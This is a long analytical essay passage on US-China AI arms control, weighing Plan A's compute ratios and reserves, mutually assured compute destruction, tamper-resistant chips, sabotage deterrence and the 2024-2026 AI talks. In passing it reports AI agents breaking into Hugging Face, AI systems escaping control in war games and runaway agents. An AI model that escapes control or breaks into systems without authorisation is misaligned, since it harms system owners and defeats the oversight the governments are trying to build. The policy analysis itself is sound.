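Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the governments would find the chips. Because so few companies design and make AI chips, Washington and Beijing could order them all to supply only licensed customers, and send auditors to check. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both sides could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* expects this to find 98.5% of all chips, and calculates that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

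To people who think a secret project would be faster, Kokotajlo replies that if so few chips were enough to build superintelligence in two years, the open projects could do it in a few months with all the rest. This is reassuring only if the open projects learn of the secret one in time, since they would be holding back under the deal.

He is more worried that China's government may not know where all of the country's smuggled chips are. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimate that these make up about a quarter of China's total. Even if Beijing wanted a deal and told the truth, it couldn't prove that nobody was using those chips in secret.

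Once training resumed, both countries would raise the limit on model capability at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI that matches the best human experts and use it to work on making more powerful systems safe. Anyone could read how companies trained these models, but the models would stay under guard.

### A ratio for the deal and a ratio for its collapse

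According to Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, the plan sets one division of the world's compute for chips in use and another for chips in storage.

| | Compute in use, 2040 | Stored reserves |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 45% | 12% |
| United States to China | 1.75 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

Neither side could destroy the other's reserves, which are divided in the same proportions as the world's compute was before the deal. If the deal collapsed and both countries lost their new data centres, each would fall back on its reserves, and the United States would again have ten times as much compute as China. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when the governments sign and a million in 2040, with the United States then using 350,000 and China 200,000. If the reserves were as large as the original stock, losing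 the new data centres would leave the United States with 80 units and China with 8.

The reserves address the commitment problem. Under the deal, the American advantage over China would shrink from 10:1 to 1.75:1 in about ten years, which would tempt Washington to leave early. With the reserves, Washington could let China grow and still recover its old advantage in chips if China later abused its new strength.

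But it couldn't recover everything. Chinese companies would have read ten years of published American research, and Forethought expects them to have also caught up in chip technology. With 8 units, the same algorithms as the Americans and much better factories, China would be in a stronger position than it is now.

Kokotajlo says that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms as a concession to China, in exchange for locking in its lead in compute. For chips in use, China would have 57% of the American total, close to the 60% naval ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 and later rejected.

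The plan is also meant to stop economic growth from shifting the balance. Alexander gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The plan would therefore confine the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor, and limit it to one doubling a year by capping compute and letting countries trade their allowances.

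The two governments would still have to agree on their relative power: their shares of compute, what each would keep after a collapse, and how fast their economies could grow. The plan leaves those questions to the treaty talks, and Kokotajlo has no strong opinion about the answers. He expects the two sides to settle them by "horse trading", adding and removing concessions until both can accept the result. He may be right that they would agree, but the plan still depends on the agreement that realists say is so hard to reach.

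### How each side could destroy the other's data centres

The paper calls its enforcement method mutually assured compute destruction and suggests two ways to do it. The first is to build new American chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips that likewise need a code from the United States. Either government could then switch off the other's chips without hurting anybody.

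Engineers might find a way round the codes, so the second method is cruder. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. Neither country could defend its data centres there. If Chinese troops crossed into Mongolia, the Americans there would presumably wreck their own chips rather than let China take them. Kokotajlo contrasts this with today's data centres in Northern Virginia, near Washington, which China could destroy only by firing missiles at the United States. He isn't committed to those two host countries, and thinks others would take the data centres in return for money or influence over AI.

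The method gets harder with more than two powers. Forethought asks where Europe would put its data centres if European companies caught up. If some were near the United States and others near China, the United States couldn't destroy them all on its own. It would have to rely on China to destroy the rest, and China and Europe might break the deal together.

### Why a collapse could be worse than no deal

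During the pause, companies would go on building data centres. Forethought compares these to dry tinder stacked around a fire that a city has stopped at its gates. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster. Plan A estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times faster. The table applies that estimate to the growth of compute in Plan A's scenario.

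| Year | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 | about 25 times faster | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | about 600 times faster | less than a day |

A country that broke the deal could also start using every banned training technique, because companies would have published them all. More countries would have enough compute to try. In 2040, a government that feared a secret project abroad might have only hours to respond and might decide to act first.

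How much this matters depends on how dangerous one thinks a race would be without the plan. Forethought points out that if an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a lack of chips would have prevented an explosion and the risk of extinction was only 10%, ten years of building data centres could raise that risk a lot.

The plan proposes compute destruction as the answer to this problem. It calls for more compute partly because that can make AI safer. With plenty of chips, companies can use large models that reason in readable words, whereas a smaller model of equal ability may have to reason in numbers that nobody can follow. Forethought accepts this as a serious advantage but leans towards starting with a ban on new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that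 went badly, but if they began with more chips and changed their minds, they would have to persuade everyone to destroy extremely valuable property.

Starting with software would also change the balance of power, because it would let China rise to more than half the American level of compute. A ban on new data centres would instead leave the United States with about ten times as much compute as China. Beijing therefore has more reason to refuse the ban, although the ban might be safer if the agreement collapsed.

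In a comment under an article on Plan A, somebody writing as one of the plan's authors gave about a 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade by 2040, and about a 10% chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by then. The authors give a 5% to 20% chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it, although Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has revised his estimate at least once. Together, these figures imply a 2.5% to 10% chance that governments adopt the deal and that it is still in good order in 2040. Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt it, but he still prefers it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

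### Whether a cheated country would carry out the threat

Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects the other to fire back. Forethought points out that the same expectation is a problem for Plan A, which needs punishment for cheating to be certain. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the American data centres, the United States would destroy China's. Fear of that retaliation would discourage China from punishing the cheating.

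An example with invented numbers shows what China would have to weigh if it discovered that the United States had broken the deal. Suppose China values winning a race at 100, losing one at 20 and a catastrophe at 0.

- If China triggers the destruction, both countries start again with their reserves. The new race is slow, with a 30% chance of catastrophe, but China has few chips and only a 20% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. That is worth 0.7 × (20 + 16), or about 25.
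- China also loses its data centres and much of its industry. If that costs 20, triggering the destruction is worth about 5.
- If China races instead, it keeps its chips and has a 35% chance of winning, but the race is much faster. With a 60% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.4 × (35 + 13), or about 19.

China would race, since it would carry out the threat only if it thought a fast race was at least 89% likely to end in catastrophe. That threshold is high partly because of the reserves. If the governments had divided them 35 to 20, so that China kept its 35% chance of winning, the threshold would be about 72%. The reserves make the deal safer for Washington, but they also make Beijing less willing to enforce it.

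The opposite is true for the United States, because triggering the destruction would restore its tenfold advantage. An American president worried about China's growth might be tempted to do so even if China had kept every rule. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a similar temptation for China. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might destroy everyone's chips to come out ahead. Each government could expect the other to think this way.

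Carrying out the threat would also become more destructive every year. Forethought argues that destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, since a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild them. The plan therefore puts factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy, and by the late 2030s these would contain most of the physical economy. Kokotajlo sees an advantage in this, since both countries would have more to lose each year if the deal broke down. That gives both a good reason to preserve the deal, but it also gives a potential cheat more reason to think that nobody would respond.

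A government may also respond too slowly. If an intelligence explosion takes a day, three days of deliberation is too long, and the cheating country could copy its new model to a safe place before anyone destroyed its chips. Forethought suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its data centres, and perhaps letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. Automatic bombing would remove the risk of hesitation, but both governments would have to trust those systems not to destroy most of their economies by mistake.

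### Who would accept the terms

Forethought also worries that the plan would strengthen China. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed anything, China would enter the race with more than half as much compute as the United States, equally good algorithms and a larger industrial base. China might win, which Forethought thinks would probably lead to a single global dictator. Forethought doesn't consider this decisive, because it thinks the plan reduces the risk of losing control of AI by more than it raises the risk of Chinese dominance, but it would prefer a version that kept the balance closer to the present one. Kokotajlo says Americans who find the terms too generous can ask for something in return or propose a less generous deal.

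Chinese officials may find the same terms too harsh. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays one commentator's view that China would accept equality with the United States in AI but not a deal that made American superiority official. If this is right, Mowshowitz thinks there is probably no bargaining range, since even a wise and cooperative American government couldn't concede equality without getting a great deal in return. Friedman's objection that whatever attracts Beijing will repel Washington has the same basis. Mowshowitz adds, however, that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible until they were signed.

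Plan A doesn't fit neatly into either side of this dispute because it would give the United States and China roughly equal models but unequal numbers of chips. Alexander thinks China would welcome an "enforced tie" because it is losing the race. But even with equal models, the United States could still be able to run 1.75 times as many copies as China. Whether Beijing considered that equality would probably depend on how well its robots and factories made up the difference.

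Kokotajlo doubts that either government wants the deal yet. He thinks China's leaders don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously and believe that waiting favors them. He thinks they probably won't sign while they believe that. They might change their minds if they saw that they couldn't catch up before the United States built superintelligence. He guesses that the United States would be harder to persuade, because a country in the lead is more likely to be satisfied with how things are. If he is right that the side falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal, the two governments would rarely want one at the same time, unless both were frightened of AI or neither knew who was ahead.

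He offers some evidence that fear can quickly change this. In about 100 war games his team has run, the players representing the two governments often agreed to a radical shutdown, though usually after an AI system had escaped control. Players don't have to face voters or generals, so the results show only that the idea occurs to people under pressure.

Kokotajlo has also come to think that the plan should have started with the United States regulating its own companies, for example by making them use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and training, down from perhaps half now. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25% to 50%, and China's too, since Chinese companies copy so much from American ones. He describes these ideas as tentative. If the guess about copying is right, the United States could begin with a limit that needs no agreement on relative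 power and bring China in later.

### Disputes after the signing

The ratios in Plan A divide the chips, but the two governments would also have to decide what companies may do with them. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but the Americans want to ban it because they approve models by testing them before release, and such a model could pick up dangerous abilities afterwards. The American president phones Xi Jinping. They bargain, threaten and yell at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

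*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two countries would have settled the matter this way without a deal, and asks whether the plan is to hold "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". It argues that an agreement is supposed to narrow what the parties can fight over, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system does. Without such a procedure, it argues, officials in both countries would be reluctant to put their economies at a rival's mercy, because they would be accepting a definite danger to avoid an uncertain one.

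Kokotajlo thinks case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation. He replied that his team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better structure if the critic offered one. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself keep governments from signing.

The critic is right that the missing procedure matters more here than in an ordinary treaty, because the last resort is so destructive. But the trade example doesn't prove that a procedure would constrain a great power. The United States blocked the appointment of judges to the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear cases. If the United States wouldn't accept a panel's rulings on steel tariffs, it might not accept a ruling on AI research.

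Kokotajlo thinks a better comparison is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. The two governments had been close to enemies, and Soviet spies were stealing secrets from the American atomic bomb project throughout. Officials still coordinated constantly on attacks and supplies, without needing to settle first how they would divide power after the war. However, they were fighting an enemy that both could see, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it. Washington and Beijing would need to be as sure about the danger from AI as the wartime allies were about Germany.

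### Limits built into the chips

Aarne and Petrie's proposal for tamper-resistant chips, published in June 2025, would make punishment less important because the chips themselves would block forbidden training runs. Under Plan A, by contrast, a government has to notice a violation and then decide to destroy things in response. The two governments could use the chips to guarantee a balance of power, and they could write the rule in several ways.

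One proposal is to cap the lead. The chips might block any training run more than twice as large as the rival's largest. If China's largest run had taken 10²⁶ FLOP, American companies could go up to 2 × 10²⁶ and would then have to wait for China to do a larger run. They would keep a lead, but China would know how large that lead could get, at least in the size of training runs. But China would set the pace for both countries. By staying at 10²⁶, it could hold the United States at twice that for as long as it liked, and use the time to catch up in algorithms or robots.

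Another proposal is a mutual veto, under which both governments would have to sign off on raising the ceiling. Neither could then leave the other behind by training a larger model, and a government worried about safety could stop the process alone. Suppose the United States wanted to raise the ceiling tenfold because it had ten times as many chips to run the new models on. China could refuse until it received more chips. The veto would therefore give China some bargaining power over the ratio, even though the rule concerned only the size of training runs.

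Aarne and Petrie's chips would make promises about the future easier to believe. In the earlier example of the commitment problem, the rising country couldn't bind itself not to use its new strength. It could if its chips physically blocked the training run it needed for a decisive advantage. That would answer the realist argument, but only for advantages that come from large training runs on chips with the lock. Old chips don't have it, and neither would chips from a secret factory. Forethought warns of a similar weakness in Plan A's codes, since a cheat might secretly disable the mechanism before breaking the deal, and the rival might not find out until it tried to use it.

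Better locks on the chips could persuade each government that the other will keep a bargain, but the two would still have to agree on what the chips should enforce. A two-to-one lead is a ratio, like the 5:3 ratio for American and Japanese battleships, and a veto gives each government an equal vote.

### A joint project

The United States and China could avoid competing to train the best model by training it together. They might put their most advanced chips in a few secure, jointly staffed sites and give both governments the finished model at the same time. Neither could gain a lead from the project, so they would not have to work out how large a lead was safe.

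But each government would also have its own resources outside the project. If the United States kept ten times as many chips at home, it could run ten times as many copies of the joint model. China might get more from each copy because of its factories. The partners would also have to decide who could order the project to stop, and what would happen if one of them copied the model and left. These are questions about relative power, and they would be harder to put off than under a cap, because the two governments would face them every day while running the project together.

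They would also have to decide who else could see the work. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader opposed publishing the research. He or she proposed instead that Chinese officials and scientists should be constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while strict laws kept their discoveries from everyone else. That would slow research and keep dangerous methods away from other countries. Another participant pointed out that if somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence with very few chips, both governments would know about it, and each could use it in secret. The arrangement would then last only if each government feared superintelligence enough to refuse to build it even when it could do so undetected.

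Publishing everything doesn't solve this problem, because both governments and many others would then have the same discovery. But it gives smaller countries a reason to support the deal, because their companies can catch up. A closed partnership would leave them dependent on Washington and Beijing, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left most countries without nuclear weapons.

### Sabotage without a treaty

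In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain control over the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centre. The three thought sabotage was easy enough that the great powers already deterred each other this way, whether or not they had planned to.

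Nobody would have to sign an agreement or count chips. The United States could keep its tenfold advantage as long as it didn't use it to seek dominance. But a state that can't build superintelligence without being attacked has to move at a pace its rivals will tolerate. Washington and Beijing would have to work out which projects were acceptable through threats and perhaps a few attacks. They would still be bargaining over relative power, but without a written agreement or inspectors, and either side could more easily misunderstand the other.

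The main doubt is whether the threat is credible. Suppose China suspects that an American project is about to succeed, which would mean a loss of 100 for China, and that either bombing or covert sabotage has a 50% chance of stopping it. If bombing has a 5% chance of starting a war in which China would lose 500, the expected loss from war is 25, and bombing is worthwhile only if China is more than 50% sure that the project would succeed. If covert sabotage has only a 1% chance of starting that war, it is worthwhile once China is more than 10% sure. A threat to bomb would therefore be credible only when the evidence was strong. A threat of covert sabotage would be credible even on weak evidence, so governments would probably also use it against projects that were no threat.

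Strong evidence would be hard to get. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this point about compute destruction, but it applies here too. Radar can detect incoming missiles, and both sides know it. Nobody has an equivalent for superintelligence, and governments would rely on experts who disagree with one another. Under Plan A, inspectors would at least be inside the data centres. Without a treaty, China would have to judge an American project from spying and satellite pictures.

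The effects of sabotage also may not last. A corrupted training run can be repeated, and a government that expects attacks can spread its chips over many sites or bury them. The country with more chips can keep more spare sites, so the ratio of compute between the two countries matters here too. Suppose each side can disable 5 units of the other's compute. The United States would go from 80 to 75, and China from 8 to 3. If a dangerous project needed 5 units, China could no longer run one, while the United States could still run 15. Deterrence would then hold China back much more than the United States, unless China compensated by threatening something worse than sabotage.

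## What Washington and Beijing say they would accept

Both governments have to prefer a treaty to no deal, whether or not it sets a ratio of chips. Neither appears to have proposed a limit on computing power to the other, so outsiders don't know the minimum terms each would accept. Their talks since 2024 give some clues.

### The talks so far

| Date | What the governments did | What it restricts |
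|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva | Nothing |
| November 2024 | Agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | One military use |
| September 2026 | Agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Nothing |
| November 2026 | Agreed in Shenzhen that humans must be involved in military decisions, according to the American side | Military uses, not yet defined |
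| November 2026 | Agreed on "joint guardrails", according to President Trump | Not yet known |

In Geneva, American officials raised the risks of advanced AI and China's misuse of it. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, above all the export controls that bar sales of the best chips to China. The two governments held no second round of talks before President Biden left office. It was easier for Biden and Xi Jinping to agree that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make it. A country with a tenth of its rival's compute also gives up no more than its rival by making that promise.

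The incident channel still lacks rules. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts a hospital. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, an incident that would fit Triolo's description but perhaps not Chan's.

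The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer still. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese account of the meeting calls for AI to stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems. The article also raises the question of whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. If only the operation needed approval, a commander could approve an attack by 500 drones and let software pick every target.

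The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it isn't clear whether it took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He had earlier mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

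Nothing on that agenda would cap chips or training runs. The accords on human control restrict how armies may use AI, but companies in both countries remain free to build more capable models. The main limits on compute between the two countries are American export controls, which China has never accepted.

### Washington wants to stay ahead

Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred term for AI. He calls the technology almost completely good, though he says somebody has to watch it. He had also argued that regulation would slow American innovation and help China take the lead, so his announcement of joint guardrails on 20 November was a surprise. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or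 when anyone would negotiate them.

At the same briefing he said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres outside the country. That would rule out the American data centres in Mongolia that Plan A suggests, and make it hard to keep chips in a neutral country as a guarantee of good behaviour.

The Pentagon's position leaves more room for a deal, though not an equal one. Elbridge Colby, its head of policy, says in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) that the United States seeks "strategic stability" with China and is open to some kind of bargain. But he insists on a "favorable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific". Colby was talking about the region in general, not AI. If the administration applied the same standard to compute, it could accept a freeze at a ten-to-one US advantage but would have trouble accepting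 an equal cap.

In May 2026, Anthropic argued for a US lead over China in AI. It said tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation might let the United States lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, roughly two to three times the present gap between the two countries' best models. In its view, a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with China, but says they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage in capability.

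The arms-control record only partly supports this last claim. American shipbuilding capacity helped persuade Japan to accept a lower ratio in 1922. But the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan when it had no atomic bombs, and it capped its missiles only after it had largely caught up. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies that the controls would hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy as well as a stated concern about authoritarian power.

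Four months later, Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier treated the lead over China as time that democracies could use to slow down. If they can slow down only by as much as they lead, the size of the lead determines how long they can do so. If American companies halved their present speed while Chinese companies kept theirs, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a 24-month lead would last four years. Chinese companies might slow down too, since they copy from American ones, and the lead would then last longer.

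The essay and the May paper are therefore compatible. Washington would first widen its lead and then use some of it to make AI safer, which wouldn't require Beijing's agreement. But if Washington did seek an agreement, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the offer was meant to keep China in second place, because an American company had said publicly that the best time to talk was when China was far behind.

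### The case against any AI arms control

Some Americans would reject a limit on any terms. Colin Gray, who thought arms control impossible between the enemies who need it, helped found the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington where Payne and Costlow have both worked. Much of their case is about how democracies respond to arms limits. Costlow points out that Congress let the American fleet stay below its treaty limits for years while Japan built up to its limits. By the same reasoning, a cap on compute might lead American politicians to cut AI spending further than the treaty required, and China might not follow.

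Under a compute cap, however, private companies would do the building. They currently want more chips than they can get, so they would probably use their whole allowance.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in 2023 that some governments would ignore global controls on AI and that enforcing them could take sweeping surveillance or even force. He was mostly addressing worldwide schemes, including proposals to bomb rogue data centres. His objection applies well to the MIRI researchers' draft, which includes a threat to bomb data centres. It applies much less to an incident channel, and Thierer favours continuous communication between countries about AI risks.

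### What Beijing asks for

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. It calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes using monopolies and coercive measures to obstruct other countries' AI. Speaking about the bilateral dialogue, a foreign ministry spokesman called for the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. China can expect support there from many developing countries.

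An equal right to develop AI is compatible with an equal cap or a training-run threshold that applies to everyone, but not with a freeze at the present ratio. But Chinese officials could also read it as a right to keep developing, in which case any cap that stopped Chinese companies from building data centres would violate it. The wording allows both readings, and Beijing has had no concrete offer that would force it to choose.

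Xi has also asked for a relationship of "strategic stability", the phrase Colby uses. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that he and Trump had given it a new meaning based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and the two governments will draw up an action plan for it. Colby pairs it with a favourable balance of power. American and Soviet negotiators also used the phrase in the START talks without agreeing on what it required.

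Chinese scholars connect stability with disputes outside AI. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Wu Xinbo of Fudan University says that how Washington handles Taiwan directly affects stability. He Weiwen, of a Beijing think tank, wants the United States to take concrete steps to repair the damage from its newest chip restrictions. The newspaper is state-run and is unlikely to quote scholars who disagree. Still, their remarks suggest that Beijing would raise both subjects if Washington proposed a limit on compute. Such a negotiation would be closer to Morgenthau's settlement than to a bargain about chips alone.

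Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, describes a Chinese suspicion that American proposals for limits are a trap. This is an American negotiator's view of the other side's thinking, but it agrees with Tong Zhao's account of Chinese strategists' distrust. A limit could be a trap if China stopped building while the United States kept its better chips and algorithms. A fairer ratio would address that fear, but not the fear that inspectors would learn where to strike.

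China's suspicion does not lead it to refuse every agreement. It accepted one, the 2024 accord on nuclear weapons, but that accord had no inspectors and did not require China to give up anything it was using.

### Chips as a bargaining issue

Washington tightened its export controls in November 2026, even though Beijing has complained about them since Geneva and relaxing them is the obvious concession for Washington to offer. Three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced American chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a report carried by Head Topics, says exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the company is based in the United States.

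Beijing called the move "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. On 1 December China's commerce ministry said the rules on renting computing power were an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would have suited a bargain better than selling them. Suppose Washington let the companies rent 100,000 chips in Malaysia in return for a cap on training runs. If China broke the cap, Washington could have the access cut off within hours, whereas chips already installed in China would keep working for years. That would ease the worry that a concession makes the other side a stronger opponent later. But it would also leave China's AI companies dependent on American goodwill, so Beijing would offer less in return.

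Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips, and that he would accept selling none. According to Head Topics, he also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell in quantity around the end of 2024, so the chips would then be about four years old. If Huawei stays three to four years behind Nvidia, as Epoch AI expects, it would by then be making chips similar in quality to Blackwell, though in much smaller numbers.

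Even the chips that Washington allows China to buy may be worth less to Beijing than Americans assume. In TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200s it is permitted to buy because it is trying to build its own chip industry. But Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Both accounts can be true if Chinese companies want the chips but their government would rather they bought Huawei's. Since the government would be the one signing a treaty, an offer of chips might fail even if it pleased the companies.

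Holding the AI dialogue within trade talks creates another difficulty. China's commerce ministry says the first session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Negotiators who also handle tariffs and farm exports can easily trade a chip licence for soybean purchases, but trading it for data centre inspections would be harder because military and intelligence officials would need to take part.

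### Why the results are so thin

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the present relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. That gives the United States no reason to stop while it can still pull away and China no reason to accept second place.

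The pattern of agreements fits this explanation. The two governments have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans involved in military decisions, none of which changes who is ahead. On issues that do affect the balance, such as chips, they have moved further apart. Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their advantage even while the two governments cooperate on military safeguards.

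Domestic politics could produce much the same pattern. Trump objects to controls on AI in general, not just to a treaty with China, and he wants Americans to build more data centres even though voters from both parties opposed unlimited building in the midterm elections. Among his officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. A president who thinks AI is almost completely good has little reason to limit it, whatever the ratio. Kokotajlo's impression is that China's leaders don't take loss of control very seriously. If he is right, they too would have little reason to limit AI, although Xi said in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control.

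Trump says he opposes regulation because it would help China. This seems to support McGuire, but politicians who dislike regulation for other reasons would also find that argument useful. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a government that doubts the danger will care more about who gets ahead, as in the earlier example where a low estimate of the chance of catastrophe made racing the better choice.

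Political divisions within the American administration may partly explain Washington's refusal to discuss a cap on compute, though the evidence is slight. The American and Chinese militaries have been working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The South China Morning Post, as cited by the Korea Times, reports that differing views within the administration have slowed progress, even though such a memorandum would hardly affect the balance of power. The two militaries are still talking, and held a working group on crisis communication in early November and another on unsafe encounters at sea later that month.

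The AI dialogue is also at an early stage, having begun in September 2026. The United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years to get from the opening of the SALT talks in 1969 to the agreements of 1972.

### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

The two explanations make different predictions about events that change one obstacle and leave the other in place.

| Event | If the balance is the main obstacle | If politics or doubt is |
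|---|---|---|
| The governments discuss equal rules for testing models before release | They can agree | They fail to agree |
| A serious accident frightens both governments | They still can't agree on a cap | A cap becomes possible |
| A new American president favours regulating AI at home | Washington regulates but refuses a cap with China | Washington becomes willing to discuss a cap |
| The American lead grows to two years | Washington becomes more willing to slow down | Washington still refuses |

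The first event could come soonest. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the US-China dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If testing delayed every release in both countries by two months, a seven-month American lead would still be seven months. Chinese law already requires companies to register many public AI services before launch, so such a rule would probably be politically easier for Beijing than for Washington. If the two sides rejected it, relative power would be a poor explanation, unless they disagreed about who would check the tests.

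The accident is a weaker test because either motive could explain the response. The September agreement came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and Bessent's interest in runaway agents suggests that such incidents had some influence. But the two governments responded with a channel for warnings, which doesn't change the balance of power between them. The incident was also far too small to show what they would do after a disaster.

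Even people who think the balance matters most could dispute the last row. By Amodei's reasoning, a longer lead gives Washington more time to spend on safety. A realist might instead expect a government with a two-year lead to keep going, because it would be closer to a decisive advantage. A wider gap might make a limit attractive to China, as Japan's weaker position did for Japan in 1921, or it might deepen China's suspicion of a trap. Chinese officials would probably have to say more about the terms they want before anyone could tell which.

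A concrete offer would produce better evidence than any of these events. If Washington proposed an equal cap, with enough rented chips for China to reach it at once, and Beijing refused because of the inspectors, then the ratio would not have been the obstacle. If Beijing accepted and the Senate rejected the treaty because it gave up the American lead, the realists would have a much better case.
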